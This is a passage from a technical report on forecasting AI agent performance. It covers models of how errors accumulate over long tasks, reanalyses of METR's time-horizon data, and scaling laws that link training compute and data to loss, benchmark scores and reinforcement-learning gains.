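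If n is proportional to human time and we ignore the task effects and noise, this formula is the Weibull curve with α in place of k. In the one-hour example, the total surprisal is 0.69 at one hour. At four hours it is 2.77 if α is 1 and 1.59 if α is 0.6, which gives the same success rates as before, 6% and 20%. Unlike the three simple curves, the formula also allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

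Ududec built the model to explain three puzzles in METR's results, including why the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. This follows if progress changes only the model effect and not α, because every horizon is then multiplied by the same factor. The same is true of the log-logistic curve with a fixed β, so this puzzle doesn't help to choose between the curves.

The other two puzzles concern the differences between the models' actual results and the predictions from METR's curve. First, groups of models did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Second, groups of tasks were unexpectedly easy or hard for the same models. If the curve captured everything systematic, one model's prediction errors would not help predict another's.

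Ududec's model removed the blocks among AI models, but he didn't say in the talk which part of the formula did this. The task effects may be the reason, because many models will fail a task that is unusually hard for its length, whether or not agents fail step by step. He also didn't specify what counts as a step in an agent's actual output, or what doing it "well enough" means, so nobody can yet check the conditional probabilities against records of real runs.

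The blocks among tasks remained. The choice of tasks could explain them, since METR's tasks come in families of similar problems, but Ududec wasn't sure and thought the model might still be missing something. Jagged abilities would produce a pattern like this, and neither this formula nor the Rasch model can represent them.

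## How do errors build up inside a long task?

A success curve compares success rates on short and long tasks. It doesn't track an agent's progress within a single task, so it can't show directly whether the risk of failure rises or falls as the work goes on.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour on the easy tasks and 1 per hour on the hard ones. After an hour, 90% of attempts at easy tasks and 37% of attempts at hard ones are still on track, or 64% overall. Of these, 75% are still on track after the second hour, and 83% of those are still on track after the third. The agent's failure rate never changes on any task, but it appears to become more reliable as it works because most attempts at hard tasks fail early. After one hour, 71% of the remaining attempts are at easy tasks.

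This changes how to read Hamilton's Weibull curves, in which k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. A k below 1 means a falling failure rate. Zhao proves that if tasks differ in difficulty but otherwise follow one pattern, k within each task could equal the fitted value or any higher number. A fitted k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within every task. In one simulation with a constant failure rate within every task, the fitted k was 0.53. Collecting more results of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, because all three can produce exactly the same curve.

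METR's S-shaped curve has this problem too. Constant failure rates that differ between tasks could produce the whole curve if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 easily meets that condition, with an 80% horizon of a little over one hour and a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

If the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length, combining easy and hard tasks can hide a rise in the failure rate but can't create one. When each task has a constant failure rate, the overall rate falls or stays level.

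### Small errors that add up

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying simple, repetitive tasks in which each step has one right answer, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. They can then count a task's steps instead of estimating how long it would take a person.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain errors through attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier token. Each step of an addition requires only two digits and a carry, so every other token should get no weight. They suppose that real models give these irrelevant tokens a little weight. Each one adds a small error to the result, the errors add up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold.

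To turn this into a formula, they compare the real model with an imaginary one that does the task perfectly. The largest gap between the two during a run has q components, one for each way the output could plausibly go wrong. Each component follows a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the task's length, c. The accuracy is the chance that the gap stays below the threshold, which works out as

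accuracy = P(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_q² < q / (r c²))

where each z is an independent draw from a standard bell curve and r is a noise rate. Only r and q come from fitting the data. (The paper writes the same quantity as an incomplete gamma function, which also allows q to be a fraction.)

One task was to apply a list of multiply-and-add instructions in order. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fitted q was about 1 and r was 0.000057. With those values, the formula compares with a constant error rate as follows.

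| Steps | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 84% |
| 100 | 81% | 70% |
| 200 | 49% | 49% |
| 400 | 26% | 24% |

Over a long task, accuracy stays nearly perfect for more steps than it would if the error rate per step were constant, then drops faster. One explanation is that errors at different steps are linked, because a model whose attention is slightly wrong at one step is wrong in much the same way at the next.

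Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks and three models, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in almost every case, including on tasks where the prompt explained the method, so the errors on those tasks probably didn't come from failing to find a method. But the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model was switching methods at different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model follow a single method, and the formula then fitted.

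Raju and Netrapalli also tried to reduce the errors. If stray attention causes them, labels that make the right digit easier to find should help. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit's place, and Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This result is better evidence for the mechanism than the fitted curves, because a version of the formula in which the small pushes are unrelated to one another fits about equally well. They rejected that version mainly because its values of q were hard to interpret.

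### Accuracy cliffs

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found similar curves for five models replacing letters by a rule, adding integers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. A constant error rate did not fit any of the 19 accuracy curves. Models were nearly perfect up to some length, then their accuracy collapsed. It fell to 50% at between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and task.

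They described these cliffs with the formula

S(n) = e^(−b n g^(n−1))

where n is the number of steps, b is the error rate for a single step, and g is the factor by which that rate grows with each step added to the task. The fitted values of g were between 1.003 and 1.10. At 1.02, the error rate per step is about 2.6 times as high in a 50-step task as in a one-step task. The data don't favour this formula over other curves with a cliff. A Weibull curve, with k above 1, did best on 14 of the 19.

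Hou and colleagues also borrowed a model that physicists use for magnetic materials, in which many small magnets point up or down and influence one another. Here each step is either right or wrong. The prompt pushes every step towards being right, while random links between pairs of steps make some outcomes tend to agree and others tend to differ. A task with n steps has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the disturbance from the links grows roughly as n², while the push from the prompt grows only as n. For weak links this gives

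log S(n) ≈ −A n − B n²

where A and B are positive constants. The second term hardly matters in short tasks and dominates in long ones, which produces the cliff.

This model describes how errors build up but doesn't explain why. The n² growth follows from assuming that the links stay equally strong in longer tasks. Physicists usually make links weaker as the system grows, and the cliff disappears under that assumption. The links also work in both directions, although an AI's later answers can't affect its earlier ones. Hou and colleagues acknowledge both points and say their model matches the data only qualitatively.

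A more useful prediction, which doesn't depend on the physics, is that splitting a task in half should help if the error rate grows with length. If the error rate is constant, splitting gains nothing, because the chances of getting each half right multiply to the chance of getting the whole task right. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the symbol strings in one go, its accuracy fell to 50% at about 80 symbols. Splitting the work into two parts raised that length to 136 symbols, and three parts raised it to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash combined the halves incorrectly in about a fifth of cases even when it had both right, which cancelled much of the benefit.

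### How written reasoning divides a hard choice

Models usually do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, even though each extra step is another chance to go wrong. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, explain this by treating each step as a choice among m options. They argue that the chance of choosing wrongly grows roughly as m^(2/d), where d is the number of independent features of the text that matter to the choice. With more options, each has fewer training examples and the boundaries between them are closer together. The argument gives only an upper limit on the error, but experiments with image classifiers and artificial data found the same kind of growth.

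If a chain of reasoning has n choices, the number of answers it can reach is the product of the numbers of options. Its error, however, is at most the sum of the errors at each step:

error ∝ m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d)

Suppose d is 2, so the error at each step is proportional to the number of options, and a question has 64 possible answers. Choosing the answer in one step gives 64 units of error. Two choices among eight options give 16 units, and three choices among four give 12. An uneven split, with one choice among 32 options and another between two, gives 34. Total error is lowest when every step has the same number of options, ideally e^(d/2), or about 2.7 in this example.

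Longer reasoning can also increase error. The formula gives 12 units of error when a model makes a decision through six choices between two options, and 17 when it spreads the same decision over twelve steps with several routes to each answer.

Nadgir and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with small models trained on artificial tasks. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 often made the fewest errors when their reasoning was of moderate length, but no length was clearly best for the hardest competition problems. The researchers grouped the competition problems by difficulty in the way that made the pattern clearest, which weakens that evidence. They also assume that the model can identify the plausible next steps, which may not be true of open-ended work. Still, if the theory is roughly right, the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, because six easy choices can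 be less likely to cause an error than one hard choice, even if they take a person longer.

### Earlier mistakes can cause later ones

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the simplest step-by-step model. If an agent gets each step right with chance p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing the task falls to s after

H = ln s / ln p

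steps. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% this rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point between the first and last of these agents, while the length of task they can complete grows tenfold. Exponential growth in task length can therefore continue even as gains on short tests shrink.

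Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models had everything they needed and didn't have to plan. Most were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, accuracy for the whole run fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

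Models might become less accurate during a long task because the conversation gets longer or because they react to their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Even the largest models, which were nearly perfect on that turn after an error-free history, got worse as the share of errors rose. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, this result can't come from some runs being harder than others. They suggest that a model trained to continue text will tend to continue a pattern of mistakes.

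Training models to reason before answering seems to remove the effect, at least on this task. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did just as well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they rarely looked back at those answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add more than six without writing out its reasoning.

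Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and their performance then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns helped a Gemma 3 model more, but this works only when the agent no longer needs their contents.

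### What a second run adds

Repeated attempts at the same task provide information that a success curve leaves out. In the example of easy and hard tasks, two independent attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 82% of the time if it is easy and 14% if it is hard, or 48% on average. Suppose instead that all tasks are equally hard and the failure rate falls over time, so that 64% of attempts survive the first hour and 75% of those survive the second. The success rates at one and two hours are the same in both cases, but two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed only 40% of the time in the second case, compared with 48% in the first.

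Zhao turns this into a general test. If S(t) is the chance that one attempt succeeds at length t, and k is the Weibull constant within each task, then

P(two attempts both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

When k is 1, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two attempts at a one-hour task as on a single attempt at a two-hour task, which is why both chances are 48% in the example. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, two attempts both succeed half the time on tasks of 15 minutes if k is 0.5, 30 minutes if k is 1, and 42 minutes if k is 2. When repeated attempts at the same task agree more often, the tasks must differ more in difficulty, and more of any apparent fall in the failure rate comes from mixing easy and hard tasks.

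This test assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. To interpret k as describing what happens during a run, Zhao must also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task carries the same risk as a whole one-hour task of similar difficulty, which the paper calls the prefix assumption.

A short task may well differ from the beginning of a longer one. Longer tasks may come with longer instructions and more files, which could make every step harder from the start. The final results would then look as though the agent's failure rate rose during the work. Zhao proves that final results usually can't reveal this problem, however many attempts there are. As long as success falls with length, a single curve can fit the results as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one. Testing the assumption requires tasks of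 different lengths that begin identically, and a record of whether the agent is still right at a fixed point.

### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao built such tasks from multiply-and-add instructions like those in Raju and Netrapalli's experiment. The first 24 steps of each 48-step task also formed a complete task. Zhao committed to the main tests before seeing their results, although only Zhao's own dated files record this, not an outside registry.

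The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 of these tasks eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs at the shorter length and 573 of 800 at the longer one, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Its success rate on those 24 steps was lower at the longer length for 65 tasks, higher for 17 and equal for 18. Two further sets of 100 tasks gave gaps of between 9.5 and 14 percentage points.

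Tasks of 24 steps were too easy for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao used 48 and 96. Continuing the task to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 points. In 69 of the 800 longer runs, the model gave no readable answer, which counted as a failure. Even if all of those runs had got the first 48 steps right, accuracy would still have fallen by at least 22.8 points.

The prefix assumption therefore failed for both models. To find out why, Zhao gave them the longer lists of numbers but asked for only the first half of the results. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps had little clear effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and asking for more steps lowered it by 11.4. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far too few to overload a modern model. But they also led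 it to write about 40% more, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of finding the right number from the risks of longer reasoning.

On at least some tasks, both models were also more likely to fail in the second half of the longer run than in the first. This comparison doesn't need the prefix assumption. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. This agrees with Hou and colleagues' results on splitting, but restarting this way requires someone to know that the intermediate number is right.

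Zhao also estimated k from the final results alone. In all five comparisons on Qwen3-8B, this estimate was higher than the one from the step-by-step records. Both estimates were well above 1, so in this case an analyst with only the final results would correctly conclude that the failure rate rose but would overestimate how steeply.

### METR's results, read again

Zhao then applied the test for repeated attempts to METR's public data, where repeated attempts at a task usually have the same outcome. In the main analyses, k was not reliably below 1 for any model. It was reliably above 1 for all five leading models on METR's original suite and nine of the ten on the newer one, whereas Hamilton's curves seem to suggest a k below 1.

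The result is less certain on the newer suite. When Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models on that suite had a k reliably above 1, though three of the five on the original suite still did. Across all the models Zhao could analyse on the newer suite, the typical estimate of k fell only from about 1.5 to 1.3. Using fewer tasks widens the margins of error, which may explain part of the change, but Zhao could not establish the cause.

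Attempts that METR launched together might also have the same outcome because they shared a technical fault, which would raise the estimate of k. When only attempts from different batches were compared, k was still reliably above 1 for all five leading models on the original suite, but on the newer suite for only three of the five models with enough data. All these results also depend on the assumptions that the success curve is S-shaped, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length, and that METR's choice of which tasks to repeat was unrelated to the outcomes. The counts are not corrected for testing many models at once.

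A value of k above 1 would have two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work, for instance because mistakes accumulate, or tasks that take people longer may be harder for agents from the first step. METR's data can't separate these explanations, because no METR task has both a short and a long version with the same beginning. But the data give no good reason to believe that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work.

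### Agents that can repair their work

These experiments leave out much of what agents do. An agent that can run code could finish most of the synthetic tasks with a short program. The tests also usually count any wrong step as a failure, even if the model could have fixed it later. But software agents routinely write code that doesn't work, run it and try again.

Repairing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If every mistake is fatal, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do lasting harm, it completes the task 90% of the time, as often as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes but fixes none.

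*Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) found that the length of task chain a model could complete was only partly correlated with how well it recovered from errors. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well despite completing only moderately long chains, a difference that a single error rate per step would not capture.

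In more realistic settings, whether agents recover from errors depends heavily on feedback. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the results of running their code showed what had gone wrong. Agents operating ordinary computer programs lacked such feedback and stayed stuck even though they noticed their errors. Differences in feedback might help explain why the same model has different time horizons in different fields. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* points out that a simple account of accumulating errors can't explain this variation.

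*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also reports that a step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. A comparison across ordinary runs could overstate how far errors spread, because wrong steps will cluster on hard tasks even if none causes the next. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting errors, but only in their synthetic task. When they read records of failed agent runs, they judged that roughly 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled a model repeating its own mistakes. They caution that judging individual steps in such records is subjective.

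Agents also miss errors when the evidence is available to them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since they studied only failures, their figures can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a well-known finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting it without outside feedback, but says the research it reviews doesn't settle the question. The finding is consistent with the mixed results Sinha and colleagues got when they asked models to check their own totals.

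The error rates and cliffs in synthetic tasks are therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can work, but the experimental methods should transfer better. A benchmark could include short and long versions of a task with the same beginning, as Zhao recommends, and record the agent's progress at a fixed point. For agents that can repair their work, it would also need to record how many of the runs that were off track at that point eventually succeeded.

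## Can training compute and data predict capabilities?

Most of the methods in the last few chapters need results from a model before they can predict anything about it. Developers have to choose a model's size and training data before those results exist. If these choices determined what the model could do, developers could forecast an agent's success before training its model. So far, they have formulas that reliably forecast how well a model will predict text. Its test scores are harder to forecast, and nobody has a comparable formula for its success as an agent.

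### A formula for training loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

A scaling law relates this loss to the resources used in training. The best-known one is

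L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and a determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and B and b do the same for limited data. Researchers find these five constants by fitting the formula to small training runs, then use it to predict the loss of larger ones.

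As an illustration with round numbers, suppose E is 1.7, A is 400, B is 1,200, and a and b are both 1/3. A model with 1 billion parameters and 27 billion tokens of training text has a loss of 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with 64 times the compute could train a model 64 times as large on the same data, which lowers the loss to 2.2. Making the model and the data each eight times as large uses the same compute but lowers the loss to 2.1. The drop from 2.5 to 2.1 raises the typical probability of the right token from about 8% to 12%.

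Kaplan and colleagues (2020) made such laws famous by showing that loss falls as a power law, meaning that multiplying a resource by ten always cuts the loss by the same percentage. In their fit, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) introduced the formula above and concluded that developers had been training models that were too large for the amount of text used. The formula's usual name comes from their model, Chinchilla.

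The Chinchilla formula fails outside the conditions it was made for, as Bryant and Liu (2026) explain in *Practical Scaling Laws*. With almost no data, it predicts a nearly infinite loss, although a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.8. It also treats repeated text as new data, and it can't represent a model too large for its data, which memorises examples instead of learning from them. Bryant and Liu propose a longer formula that fixes these problems. They tested it on nine collections of training runs, holding back the runs with the most compute or the most data, and it had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons. But each fit still holds only for one type of model, one source of data and one training method, and developers often change all three between generations.

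### From loss to test scores to agents

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any particular task. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that tokens with near-zero loss were the most common but added little to the average, which mainly reflected tokens that were much harder to predict. Those harder tokens may not be the ones that determine whether an answer is right.

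In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared the ranking with scores on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Scaling laws can also be fitted directly to benchmark scores, without using loss, but Patel and colleagues cite research by Lourie and colleagues (2025) which found that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably.

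Small errors in forecasting test scores can become large errors in forecasting an agent's success, because accuracy per step compounds over a long task. If the forecast accuracy is 99.5% per step, give or take 0.3 percentage points, an agent that can't repair its mistakes could have anywhere from a 20% to a 67% chance of completing 200 steps. The scaling formula also has no term for the scaffold or the token budget, which can change an agent's success without further training. Ordinary benchmarks miss some of the skills that agents need, as the banking experiments showed.

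### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Small models often score near zero on hard tests, and scores then climb steeply as models grow. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many examples and called them emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Giving credit for each digit would remove most of the jump.

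That reply is less comforting for agents, because all-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind. A program that is 80% correct may be useless.

Recent experiments suggest that a sudden jump in ability can be real and still have gradual causes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly built up useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the task. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models varying amounts of help with test questions. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. Forecasters therefore now care less about whether sudden abilities are real than about whether some other measurement can predict them.

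### Skills learned in order of usefulness

Michaud and colleagues' theory tries to explain how sudden gains in particular skills could add up to a smooth loss curve. They propose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a rule for continuing a numbered list, and a model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the usefulness of the quanta follows a power law:

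p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

Here p_k is the share of predictions that need the kth most useful quantum, ∝ means "is proportional to", and α is a positive constant. If α is 1, the tenth quantum is needed a hundredth as often as the first.

Suppose that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed, and that each prediction needs only one. A model that has learned the first n quanta still has extra loss on every prediction that needs a later one. Adding up those predictions gives

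extra loss ∝ 1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(α n^α)

The extra loss therefore also follows a power law. If α is 1, a model that has learned 10 quanta has about 6% of its possible improvement left, and a model that has learned 100 has about 0.6%.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of quanta a model learns is proportional to its size, N, and the extra loss falls as 1/N^α. They also assume that learning each quantum takes a fixed number of examples. Later quanta are rarer, so learning them takes more text. With α at 1, going from 10 quanta to 100 takes 100 times as much. In general, the extra loss falls with the amount of data, D, as 1/D^(α/(α+1)), which is slower than it falls with model size.

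They first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones had an odd sum, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. Small neural networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell with size at an exponent of about 0.083 across six models in the open Pythia family. They left out a seventh, the largest, which departed from the trend. If the theory is right, use of the kth most used quantum should fall as 1/k^1.08. To look for the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters mattered to each prediction. The group sizes fell as about 1/k^1.24,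 but the uncertainty in that exponent was at least 0.2. They also found that loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This fits the theory if most tokens need many quanta, but they acknowledge that a smooth learning process might be a simpler explanation.

If the theory holds, researchers could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it helps predict the training text. This would be hard for many agent skills because finished documents rarely record the failed attempts and corrections an agent has to handle. Later training also rewards success on tasks, even when the skills they require are rare in text.

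### Where do the exponents come from?

Researchers have found the quanta theory useful, but not all of its predictions have been accurate. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula that combines model size with the amount of unique text, since rereading the same text adds no new rare skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, gives equal exponents for both, which seems closer to published results.

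The original theory also treats skills as independent, although people learn to add before they learn to multiply. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises this assumption and notes that the quanta that researchers recover from models often don't correspond to recognisable skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds prerequisites to the theory. In this version, a model next learns the available skill with the highest ratio of p to κ, where p is how often the skill is needed and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the model already knows. For example, a network would learn to compute x⁸ more easily after learning to square numbers.

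Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 artificial tasks of equal complexity, and it tended to learn the more common ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. When the tasks built on one another, changing how often each one appeared could reverse the order in which the network learned them. This makes it harder to forecast from a fixed list of skills, because the order also depends on the training data. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on natural language or large models.

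*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) offers a rival account that does not rely on a power law in skills. It proposes that general features of how models learn fix the exponents, while the data affect only the other constants. One such feature is softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. The scores must keep growing for the probabilities to approach certainty. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found that in toy models this alone makes loss fall with an exponent of 1/3, which roughly matches the Chinchilla law and some open models.

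Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, instead found support for the view that exponents depend on data. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more context. From these two properties, they predicted the exponent for data without fitting any constants to the models' losses. Their predictions closely matched the results of training small language models on two very different collections of text. Their account doesn't require discrete skills. Training the same kind of model on many texts with clearly different statistics would help to decide between the two accounts, since the exponent should change only if it depends on the data.

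### What score can a training budget buy?

Developers can also predict capabilities without a theory, by looking at what others have achieved with similar amounts of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores for about 5,000 saved versions of models and tested more than 2,000 others. Models with the same pre-training compute vary widely in their scores, largely because developers train them differently afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute exceed. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute described this upper limit well.

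The table gives the estimated limits for 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly enough to train a model with 13 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated limit | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 70% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional knowledge | 56% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Large |
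| MuSR | Reasoning about stories | 54% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the limits lasted by fitting each curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many newer models scored above the curve. The researchers estimate that the limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the whole period, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The table's 54% figure for mathematics is therefore a poor guide to what a developer could achieve now.

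This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the periods after the first were only three months long and Zhang and colleagues compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. It shows that some limits barely moved from one quarter to the next, but doesn't check predictions for larger amounts of compute. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger check on the 2,400 models they tested themselves, a set that extended to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, with mathematics again the main exception.

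### Learning from models that fail

Larger models' scores on a hard test are difficult to forecast from small models that all score near zero, because many curves fit those scores equally well. Patel and colleagues instead gave each model an expert's written solution and measured how well the model predicted each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the next step of a good solution. The researchers combined ten measures, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, to get 80 possible predictors.

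A combination of these predictors ranked the 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. Patel and colleagues chose the combination using four of the six benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. Choosing the combination still requires benchmark scores for some models.

They also forecast how one model with 7 billion parameters would improve during training. Using results from the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, less than half the error of forecasts from loss (5.9) or compute (5.5). But the method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and a single training run can't show how well it would work for other models.

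Van Adrichem and colleagues instead made the tests easier. They showed models part of a worked solution, either its beginning or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, and H is the amount of help. F is a floor for models that can barely do the task, and L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve. (These letters have different meanings in the loss formula.) The constants β₁ and β₂ determine how much help has the same effect as a given increase in scale. If more help improves accuracy in the same way as a larger model, results from small models with help can stand in for those of large models without it. Setting H to zero then gives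 a forecast for the original test.

Hints improved forecasts for Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in scale, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A hinted forecast based only on models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations came within three percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, for a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. An ordinary scaling law missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The gain was largest where ordinary fits had very little information to extrapolate from. For example, using two small Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary method predicted a score of nearly 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

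These forecasts are sensitive to luck in training. With only one training run per model size, the average error for Delphi under the third method rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The approach also needs correct worked solutions, which may be scarce for the hardest tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending it to agents by replaying part of a successful run and letting the agent finish, but neither they nor Patel and colleagues tested agent tasks.

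### Predicting gains from reinforcement learning

Pre-training compute alone is becoming less useful for predicting what models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from later training and from letting models compute for longer before answering, although larger pre-training runs still help. Agents depend especially on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned rewards more likely.

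Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a scaling law for this stage. They fitted the success rate R to the compute C used in reinforcement learning:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^s)

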